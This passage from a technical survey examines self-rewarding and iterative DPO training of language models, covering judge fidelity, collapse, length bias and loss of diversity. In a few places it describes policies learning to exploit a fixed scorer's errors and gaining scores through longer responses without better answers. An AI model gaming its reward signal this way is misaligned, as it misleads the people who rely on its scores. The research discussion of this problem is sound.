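Both loops improved substantially even after correction for length, which addresses the main doubt about the original result. The benefit of training the judge is less clear. The two methods were within 0.6 points of each other after round 3, and most of the final 4-point gap appeared in a round that did not train the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

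Wu and colleagues also measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 about responses from the starting model. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked consistently, the trained judge agreed 57.4% of the time after four rounds and the untrained one 53.0%, compared with 56.0% for the starting model. Neither judge was much better than chance on these pairs. Both agreed with GPT-4 more often on the kind of pair the loop uses, when they picked the best and worst of seven responses.

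| Agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| After round 2 | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| After round 3 | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| After round 4 | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The untrained judge eventually caught up, but the trained judge was ahead when it labeled the pairs for rounds 2 to 4, which may have been enough to produce a better policy. Selection also helps a weak judge, since agreement of around 60% on widely separated responses was enough for steady gains.

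The meta-judge was also biased toward high scores. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good responses from better ones. Still, in the first round, training on pairs picked by the model's own judge led to a win rate of 27.9%, compared with 24.6% for pairs picked by Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model with 34 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling did worse because it favors long responses.

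### Judging mathematics one step at a time

A single score for a long solution gives the policy little information about where the reasoning went wrong, and the score may be unreliable. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4o's judgments agreed with people's. Its scores for complete solutions agreed at a rate of 0.32, while its comparisons of two candidate next steps agreed at a rate of 0.88.

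Their loop therefore works on single steps. At each point in a solution, the policy writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. Each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair that shares the same problem and earlier steps. The method then adds the best candidate to the solution and repeats the process. If all six tie, it discards the previous step and tries again.

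Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters trained for three rounds of DPO, using only 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. In a second loop, the models judged and trained on complete solutions. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| | 7B, whole solutions | 7B, steps | 72B, whole solutions | 72B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 51.9 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
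| Round 1 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Round 2 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Round 3 | 53.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

The averages make the comparison look more precise than it is, because two of the six benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 questions, where one extra correct answer raises the overall average by about half a point. Without those two, judging steps still does modestly better, gaining 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger one, compared with 0.9 and 0.2 for judging whole solutions.

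Most of the knowledge in this loop came from outside it. For the seed training, OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 worked solutions into steps and wrote the judgments that taught the policy to compare steps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only the judgments that agreed with a separately trained step-grading model. Seed training raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 36.1% to 51.3%, over three times the gain from the loop itself. It also raised the model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%, which then stayed between 91.6% and 92.2% during the loop. The larger model's judging accuracy was equally flat. Self-rewarding can therefore keep improving a policy even when its judging does not improve.

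### Scoring with the DPO log-ratio

A written verdict is slow to generate and often produces ties. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, avoid verdicts altogether. The derivation of DPO expresses the reward through the policy, so a model that has been through DPO already defines a score for any response:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

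This is the implicit reward, which leaves out the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$. Computing the score takes one pass of each model over the response and generates no new text.

The implicit reward, like the DPO margin, measures change from the reference, whereas sharpening uses the log-probability itself. The implicit reward is therefore higher for responses that the last round of training encouraged, even if they are still improbable.

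Their method, DICE, uses this score in a loop. In each round, the current policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the score compares the current policy with the previous one. If a round of DPO reached its optimum, the new log-ratio would equal the old reward plus a constant for each prompt. Later rounds would then add no new preferences but apply the original ones again to fresh responses, with the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.

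DICE also subtracts a length penalty, set so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Half of each round's pairs come from the original preference data. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds on two models that had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 18.20% |
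| DPO on the original pairs, two more rounds | 4.96% | 21.04% |
| Policy as a written judge, two rounds | 14.14% | 21.80% |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03% | 25.08% |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.71% | 27.55% |

Much of the implicit reward's large lead over the written judge may come from the length penalty. In a first round on Zephyr without the penalty or the original pairs, the implicit reward reached only 13.32%, barely above the starting model. Adding the penalty alone raised this to 18.88%. The paper describes no length penalty for the written judge, which scored 15.36% after its first round. Chen and colleagues also chose $\beta$ for every method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so all the scores in the table are somewhat inflated.

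They report that the implicit reward scores responses better than a separate reward model trained on the same data. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for that reward model and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 preferences. But these pairs came from the dataset that DICE built in its first round, so the implicit reward had already picked them as clear cases, while the reward models had no part in choosing them. A fairer test would let each scorer pick its own best and worst responses, as Wu and colleagues did.

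Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a broader comparison. They trained both kinds of scorer on the same preference data, using three base models and several datasets. On held-out data from the same source, the two were about equally good, and the separate reward model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, it was ahead over 90% of the time. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at worst. It also did worse when only the prompts or only the responses changed.

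DICE draws its prompts from the dataset that trained the starting model, while Lin and colleagues used new prompts, to which the implicit reward generalizes poorly. Without a length penalty, the two papers report similar gains from the implicit reward, of 0.6 points in one round on Zephyr and 1.0 in two rounds on Gemma-2B. The implicit reward is therefore a low-compute option for familiar prompts, provided that something corrects its bias toward longer responses. For new prompts, anyone who still has the preference data would do better to train a separate reward model on it.

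## Why self-judging loops stall or collapse

When the policy is its own judge, every update to its answers also changes how it judges them. Suppose a model slightly overrates answers that sound certain. It ranks a confident wrong answer above a cautious right one, and training makes confident wrong answers more probable. The same weights then judge the next round's answers. Unlike a fixed scorer, whose bias would stay the same from round to round, the model may now overrate certainty more strongly and misjudge pairs it would have ordered correctly before.

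A self-judging loop stalls when the chosen and rejected responses become so alike that training on them changes little. The model then keeps any gains it has made. In a collapse, the quality of the model's answers falls, sometimes far below where it started.

Stalling can lead to collapse, because similar responses are the hardest to rank. Suppose the judge's score for each response has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If one response is better by 1.8, the judge puts the pair in the wrong order about 10% of the time. If the difference shrinks to 0.2, the error rate rises to about 44%. DPO gives the pair the same starting weight in both cases.

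### When the two responses become alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured stalling in Llama-3.1-8B. Over four rounds of the self-rewarding loop, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two also became more similar. DPO moves the weights along the difference between the two responses' gradients. The paper proves that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the representations, so the update vanishes as the representations converge. The constant depends on the pair of responses, so the theorem doesn't predict how quickly this happens.

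The model's scores kept rising, only more slowly, though the paper calls this a collapse of training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.7% before preference training and 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after rounds one to four.

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two responses apart by taking them from different stages of training. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores them all.
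2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the current model scores the best of them above the chosen response, it replaces the chosen response.
4. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

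The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each round of the full method includes two DPO runs, so its two rounds involve as much training as four ordinary ones, though generating the extra responses takes more compute.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| With past rejected responses only, four rounds | 25.7% | 13.4% |
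| With past and future responses, two rounds | 27.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the past responses. The method beats ordinary self-rewarding on AlpacaEval 2 by 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 points for Llama-3.1-70B and almost nothing for Llama-3.2-3B. Ordinary self-rewarding barely helped the 3B model either, and Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a self-rewarding loop that already works to some extent.

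Old rejected responses help, which is surprising because a policy learns little from avoiding text it no longer writes. They may help by making the labels more accurate. If the model has improved since the start, an answer from the initial model is probably worse than one from the current model, even if the judge is unreliable. Geng and colleagues' delta learning similarly contrasts responses from a stronger and a weaker model.

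The same reasoning suggests that the method is a poor defense against collapse. Once the current model has become worse than the initial one, the method can still only reject the initial model's answers, so it would train the current model away from the better answers.

### How reliable the judge needs to be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, investigate when self-judging leads to collapse. They measure the judge with self-reward fidelity, its agreement with a trusted outside scorer, or oracle, on the policy's current responses:

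$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\right],$$

where $o$ is the oracle's score and $r$ is the model's own, both between 0 and 1. If both give only yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of responses on which they agree. It can fall because the judge has changed or because the policy has begun to write responses that the judge handles badly.

The main experiments use safety questions. The model writes five answers to each question, labels each one safe or unsafe, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. GPT-5 is the oracle, so "quality" here means the share of answers that GPT-5 labels safe. Because GPT-5 makes mistakes, fidelity measures agreement with GPT-5, not accuracy. Evaluating with a small safety classifier instead changed the measured quality by at most one point, but this was checked for only one model under one stress test.

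Two models with similar answers fared very differently over three rounds.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality before training | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| Fidelity before training | 84.8% | 71.8% |
| Quality after three rounds | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| Fidelity after three rounds | 91.1% | 44.4% |

At the start, the smaller model's answers were almost as safe as the larger model's, but it was much worse at judging answers. Altering the training prompts in stress tests also caused large drops in quality, including in models that improved on the ordinary prompts.

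To test whether fidelity causes the difference, Zhu and colleagues varied it in Llama-3.1-8B, in the first round only, by flipping a random share of the model's correct labels or correcting a share of its wrong ones. Flipping 5% of the correct labels lowered fidelity from 84.8% to 80.6%. Training improved the model when initial fidelity was at least 84.8%. Over three rounds, quality rose 0.3 points when initial fidelity was 80.6%, fell 6.1 points when it was 76.3%, and fell 13.3 points when it was 72.1%.

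Bad labels can harm any preference training, so Zhu and colleagues also ran a control without the feedback path. In it, a frozen copy of the initial model judged every later round, while the policy continued to train and write new answers. Both versions shared the same first update. The table gives the change in quality in percentage points. The first column of changes is calculated from the three-round totals.

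| Initial fidelity | Round 1 (shared) | Rounds 2 and 3, judge changes with the policy | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

This is strong evidence that the feedback path amplifies errors. At 72.1%, the flipped labels directly lowered quality by only half a point. The other 12.8 points were lost in rounds where no one altered the labels, and almost none of that loss occurred with a frozen judge. At 76.3%, quality rose in the first round before falling by 7 points, so an early improvement doesn't show that a loop is safe. At 17.0%, most of the labels were the reverse of the oracle's, and even the loop with a frozen judge kept getting worse.

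The threshold depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B improved only after enough corrected labels had raised its initial fidelity to about 80%, and then only for a round or two. Zhu and colleagues call the change from improvement to decline a phase transition, but in the larger model the results worsen fairly steadily across the three levels tested. They also caution that their point estimates don't establish statistical significance.

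Models with nearly equal fidelity can also suffer very different amounts of damage. Llama-3.1-8B started at 72.1% fidelity and lost 13 points, while Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% and lost 43. The larger model's extra errors were random and confined to one round, whereas the smaller model's errors came from its own judgments, so they were probably more systematic and could recur in every round.

Fidelity can also make a judge look better than it is. About 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were safe at the start, so a judge that labeled every answer safe would have a fidelity of about 90%, higher than the real judge's, but would produce no training pairs. If a judge were wrong 15% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, then out of 100 answers it would label about 14 of the 90 safe ones and 9 of the 10 unsafe ones as unsafe. Roughly 60% of the answers it labeled unsafe would therefore be safe,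 and many pairs would contrast two safe answers. Razin and colleagues showed that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less often, so such pairs may do harm even without a reversed label.

### Keeping the verdicts stable

Updating a model's weights to improve its answers may also improve its judging, because both abilities depend on the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and the direction that most improves its answers is $(2, 1)$, while the direction that most improves its judging is $(1, 1)$. Their inner product is 3, so a small step in the first direction also improves the judging. If wrong labels change the direction of the answer update to $(-2, 1)$, its inner product with the judging direction is −1, and a small step makes the judging worse.

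Zhu and colleagues prove both cases for a single small step. They also found that the gradient for better answers mostly pointed the same way as the gradient for better judging. In a stress test, however, the loop's actual gradient often pointed the opposite way. The theorem assumes that bad labels have already made the update point away from better judging. It doesn't show how low fidelity must be for that to happen, or that the damage accumulates over several rounds. The evidence for accumulation comes from the frozen-judge experiment.

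Freezing the judge is the simplest remedy. On ordinary prompts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5% quality with a frozen judge, only slightly below the 92.2% it reached with a changing one. But a frozen judge can't improve, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may learn to exploit its mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called Projection Decoupling Defense, which lets the judge change more slowly. Before training, the model answers 16 questions, and these question–answer pairs serve as probes. At the start of each round, the method computes how each weight affects the judge's preference for "safe" over "unsafe" on every probe. The resulting gradients span the directions in which the verdicts are most sensitive. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and $\Delta$ is the update that training would normally make, the method applies

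$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta.$$

The term $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that would change the verdicts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the method removes half of it. If only the first of two weights affected the verdicts, an update of $(4, 3)$ would become $(2, 3)$. The calculation needs no correct labels for the probes.

On ordinary prompts, the defense lowered the three stronger models' quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points. With it, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 84.4% quality instead of 45.4%, but this was still below the 88.6% it had before self-training.

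Freezing the judge sometimes worked better than the defense. Under one stress test, Llama-3.1-8B finished at 74.5% with no protection, 85.2% with the defense and 87.7% with a frozen judge. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the defense finished ahead of the frozen judge, 81.7% to 79.4%. Removing parts of the update along random directions worked less well than the defense on both models, even with updates of matching size, so the choice of directions matters. The defense added 2.4% to the running time and about 13 GB to peak CPU memory.

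The method cannot distinguish changes that harm the judge from changes that improve it. Zhu and colleagues used oracle labels to classify what it removed from Llama-3.1-8B's updates in the third round. In ordinary training, 45% of the removed part, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it, with the rest uncertain. In the stress test, 76% would have harmed it. The method is therefore most useful when the loop is already deteriorating, and it has a small downside when the loop is healthy.

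### What the convergence theory guarantees

These collapses seem to contradict Fu and colleagues, who present their theory as a safeguard against collapse, in which repeated rounds correct a poor starting model. Their guarantee for several rounds limits how often the model remains unsure of its own top response. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the share of prompts on which the top response has probability $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

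$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right],$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. As before, $\kappa_0$ is the average of one over the starting model's top probability. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start by first becoming internally consistent and then learning efficiently.

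The formula supports a much weaker conclusion, that extra rounds can at most halve the bound. By definition, $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays. For example, suppose the starting model gives its top response a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, later models are more confident, and $n$ is 10,000. The expression in brackets is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. If $c$ covered only the later models, the exponential decay would matter more, but the theorem would then assume that those models are confident, which is much of what it is meant to explain.

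Even a tighter bound would not guarantee correct answers. An ideal round makes the model's top response more probable whether or not it is correct, as in the earlier sharpening example, where response X gained probability every round. Over many such rounds, the model becomes confident in the same top response it started with.

The theorem also describes a very aggressive form of sharpening, because it requires a small $\beta$, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples, that could mean $\beta = 0.01$. A single ideal round would then raise the probabilities in that example to the power of 101 instead of 2, leaving X with practically all the probability.

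The theory and the collapse experiments are compatible. Fu and colleagues bound the model's lack of confidence in its own top response, while Zhu and colleagues measure whether an outside judge approves of its answers, and a model can become more confident as its answers get worse. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of problem in online reinforcement learning with rewards tied to the model's confidence. Mistakes the model is confident about get too much reward, and training on those rewards reinforces them.

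### Using disagreement to find bad labels

If two scorers disagree about a pair, at least one is wrong, so disagreement can identify unreliable labels without outside help. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to successive versions of one model in *CREAM*. They argue that self-rewarding goes wrong when it forces a firm preference between two responses of similar quality. Their method scores responses with the implicit reward because they consider models of around 7 billion parameters too weak to judge responses in writing.

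CREAM has both the current model and the previous one rank the responses and measures how consistent the two rankings are. If $C$ is the consistency rate, the loss for a pair is

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^{-} \succ y^{+}),$$

where the second term trains on the same pair with its label reversed. This is a soft label, like the ones in DP3O, and the loss has its minimum at a margin of $\log(C/(1-C))$. With $C = 0.8$, the target margin is 1.39, and the pair starts with a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. With $C = 0.5$, the two terms cancel at the start and the pair has no effect.

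Zhu and colleagues tested CREAM independently. On ordinary safety prompts, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 56.4% quality with CREAM and 45.4% without it, so CREAM prevented about a quarter of the loss. CREAM also ended with higher quality than plain self-rewarding in all eight combinations of model and stress test. It made little difference when plain self-rewarding was already improving the model. Qwen3-4B rose from 62.4% to 69.8% on a general-knowledge benchmark with CREAM and to 69.6% without it.

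Successive versions of a model share most of their mistakes, which limits what CREAM can detect. In the sharpening example, every version ranks X above Y and Y above Z, so the rankings agree perfectly even if Y is the correct answer. Wang, He and colleagues also prove that alternating between labeling and training converges. In their analysis, the labeling step picks whichever label best fits the model's current preferences, so the labels and the model can converge to agreement while both are wrong.

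Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare the written verdicts and the implicit reward of the same version of a model. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 50% to 52% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance. They also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the previous round's pairs, even though DPO had just trained the implicit reward to match the previous judge's labels for them. The new judge therefore contradicted its predecessor about half the time. The simpler explanation is that its verdicts were mostly noise, since it was right on only about 50% of the pairs it could rank in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may partly reflect an improving judge.

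Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR) adds a loss that pulls the two scorers' predictions together whenever one of them is more than 70% confident. It runs DPO only on pairs where both scorers currently prefer the same response, and it updates the preference labels at every training step. To reduce bias, it averages the judge's verdict over two prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B.

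| Scorer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written self-judgment | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

The loop with written self-judgment made no net progress, while SCIR beat even a strong separate reward model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of agreement, because SCIR's judge compares two responses directly while the baseline judge scores them one at a time, and only SCIR refreshes its labels during training. SCIR's responses also doubled in length, which the win rate only partly corrects for. In an ablation of the third round, removing the consistency loss lowered the score by 2.2 points and removing the agreement filter lowered it by 2.5. Each variant still scored about 4 points higher than the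 round 2 model.

Agreement is most informative when the scorers make different mistakes. If two scorers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time. Training two scorers to agree can turn the first case into the second, because one may adopt the other's errors. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this within three rounds. On RewardBench, the labels on which SCIR's two scorers agreed were more accurate than the labels from either scorer in the ordinary loop. For a version of Mistral-7B already trained to follow instructions, this accuracy rose with each round.

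A longer loop would need a check that doesn't share the policy's weights. Tan and colleagues combine rewards from several models, which weakens the link between the policy's confidence and its reward. A small sample of outside labels can also reveal a failing loop. Zhu and colleagues compared two runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a healthy one with 91% fidelity and a deteriorating one with 74%. Fidelity estimates from 32 labeled answers had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, small enough to tell the runs apart in most cases. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell below 2 points.

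## Longer responses, less variety and exploited scorers

Using a separate scorer that never changes prevents the feedback that makes self-judging loops collapse. Three problems still grow over the rounds: responses get longer, samples for the same prompt become more alike, and the policy learns to earn high scores without giving better answers.

### How a slight preference for length grows

Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with response length, and extra length doesn't improve the response. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, then at the average score gap the chosen response is longer than the rejected one in 56% of pairs with two samples per prompt, 63% with five and 79% with 200. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses turns a weak correlation into a consistent difference between them, and DPO amplifies such differences, as it did with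 Geng and colleagues' headings.

Selection lengthens responses even without training. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 2,045 characters on AlpacaEval 2. When a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, picked the best of 8 samples, the average rose to 2,259 characters, and with 64 samples it rose to 2,340.

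The DPO loss also encourages longer responses because it sums log-ratios over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token response gains 1 and a 400-token response gains 4, so small per-token changes to a long chosen response widen the margin quickly. If the rejected response ends early, training also makes the policy less likely to stop at that point.

Some models rely on length more than others. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how much of the variation in the DPO log-ratio could be explained by length alone. Length explained far more for a 1-billion-parameter model than for models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and more when training kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features.

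Averaging over tokens instead of summing was not enough to control response length in *AIPO*. The paper tested SimPO, a loss that averages this way, over several rounds, and SimPO produced much longer responses than the other losses.

These problems compound with each round. The scorer only ranks responses against one another, so it can keep ranking longer ones higher however long they all become. If responses grew 25% per round, their average length would nearly double in three rounds. In the self-rewarding experiment, response length more than doubled in two rounds.

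### Penalizing length

Liu and colleagues add the difference in length to the DPO margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LR}} = -\log \sigma\left(m + \alpha\left(|y^{+}| - |y^{-}|\right)\right).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.02 per token. Suppose the chosen response has 450 tokens and a score of 3.0, and the rejected one has 350 tokens and a score of 1.5. If training made the expression in brackets equal the score gap of 1.5, then $m + 0.02 \times 100 = 1.5$, so $m = -0.5$. The policy would move toward the shorter response even though that response had the lower score.

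That reversal requires labels that reflect the size of the score gap, but Iterative DPO's labels record only the winner. The penalty therefore mainly changes the weight of each pair. This pair starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, while a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.88. Subtracting the penalty from the scores before pairing, as Chen and colleagues did in DICE, changes this pair's scores to −6.0 and −5.5, so the shorter response becomes the chosen one.

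Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with Starling-RM-34B as a fixed scorer. The first round used existing responses. It had no length penalty because the starting model's answers were shorter than those of leading models. In later rounds the policy wrote two responses per prompt. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, where 50% means parity with a version of GPT-4.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
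|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

The penalty stopped answers from getting longer. Choosing by raw win rate alone would have favored the unpenalized model, whose answers were almost three times as long.

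On Arena-Hard, a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1%, higher than both the penalized model (20.7%) and the unpenalized one (18.1%). Two further rounds added about 21 points on AlpacaEval 2 but none on Arena-Hard. The penalized model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8%. GPT-4 was the only judge of the open-ended answers, so it is unclear how much of the AlpacaEval gain people would notice.

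### When the two responses are too similar

*AIPO* traces part of the length problem to training on the model's own responses. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on pairs of responses selected by PairRM, a small ranking model. It averaged 2,198 characters on AlpacaEval 2 after training on its own responses, compared with 1,623 after training on other models' responses to the same prompts.

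The responses in self-generated pairs were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for responses from other models. The paper suggests that PairRM ranks such similar responses unreliably and that DPO then pushes too hard to separate them. This hypothesis doesn't explain a shift toward longer responses, because random ranking errors would not favor them. A slight bias toward length in the scorer would explain it, since length decides more of the comparisons when responses are otherwise nearly equal.

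The proposed remedy gives less weight to pairs on which the reference model disagrees with the scorer. Let

$$s_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}.$$

The new loss replaces the margin $m$ with $m - \alpha\beta\,s_{\text{ref}}$ and adds an NLL term to limit likelihood displacement. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ tends to be negative when the chosen response is the longer one. For example, if the longer, chosen response has a log-probability of −120, the shorter one has −100, and $\alpha\beta = 0.05$, the pair starts with a weight of 0.27. The weight would be 0.73 if the shorter response were chosen.

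The method therefore acts as an indirect length penalty, but it has a drawback that an explicit penalty avoids. The loss gives less weight to pairs in which the reference model favors the worse response, and these may be the mistakes that training should correct.

In the Mistral experiments, the new loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% with responses of 2,423 characters. An earlier Iterative DPO model, built with the same starting model, prompt source and ranker, reached 26.4% with 2,736 characters. The new model's raw win rate was still 8 points above its length-controlled one, so some of the length problem remained. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two rates were nearly equal, at 45.3% and 46.2%. The reported checkpoints scored best on Arena-Hard among those tested, so their scores on that benchmark are somewhat optimistic.

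### Why variety shrinks

Preference training shifts probability toward the chosen responses, and even a meaningless difference in score can decide which ones are chosen. In the earlier example with a moving reference, a reward advantage of 0.1 raised the probability of one of two equally likely responses to 95% in three rounds. If both were good answers, the policy mostly stopped giving one of them for almost no gain in quality.

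An answer check should reduce variety less, because it gives every correct solution the same score. The ideal policy would then keep correct solutions in their original proportions. But training takes small steps on sampled pairs, and common solutions appear more often among the chosen responses. Suppose the policy solves a problem by method A 80% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and each appearance as the chosen response raises a method's score before normalization by 0.02. After 100 pairs, A's score has risen by 1.6 and B's by 0.4. The odds of A against B rise from 4 to about 13, so A's share grows to 93% even though B is just as correct.

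The next round then has less varied responses to train on. Ten samples would have included method B 89% of the time before this training, but only 52% of the time after it. Wrong answers can also become less varied, until most rejected responses contain the same mistake and the model learns nothing about other mistakes from the pairs.

### Keeping a varied pool

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, tried to preserve variety in a loop with known answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GSM8K or MATH and ran six rounds of DPO with an NLL term, drawing 10 or 50 solutions per question in each round and forming up to five pairs. Their method changes how the pairs come about:

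1. **Pool.** Responses from all earlier rounds stay available, sorted into correct and incorrect.
2. **Filter.** An algorithm removes responses whose meaning lies far from the rest, because the most unusual ones are often simply bad.
3. **Select.** Starting from a random response, the method repeatedly adds whichever remaining response makes the selected set most diverse.

They used two main measures of diversity. Distinct-N reflects how many different sequences of one to five words occur in a set of responses. The other measure is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of each response. The table compares the ordinary loop with DIVE at 50 samples per question, using each method's best round.

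| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-N, correct solutions | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Diversity of meaning, correct solutions | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy with one sample | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| At least one of 50 samples correct | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

DIVE clearly increased variety, including on measures that its selection step did not use, such as the number of different chains of equations. But the extra variety did not help the model solve more problems, even with 50 attempts. Samples can vary more in their wording or equations without including a solution to a previously unsolved problem.

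Drawing more samples without careful selection reduced variety further. On GSM8K, the ordinary loop's Distinct-N for correct solutions fell from 0.345 with 10 samples per question to 0.309 with 50. A pool that kept old responses and added 10 new samples per round gave more diversity than fresh pools of 10, 20 and so on up to 60, even though the fresh pools required 210 samples per question in total instead of 60. Variety that the policy loses early seems hard to recover by sampling from it later.

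In the ordinary loop, the diversity of correct solutions fell most on easy questions. It dropped by 43.8% on questions the model usually got right and by 19.7% on the hardest ones.

### One answer or any of fifty

A model can get better at giving one answer while getting worse at finding an answer in many attempts. If the success rate on a question is $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is right is

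$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table shows an invented test with one fairly easy and one hard question.

| | Success rate, easy question | Success rate, hard question | Average with 1 sample | Average with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0.5% | 47.8% | 61% |

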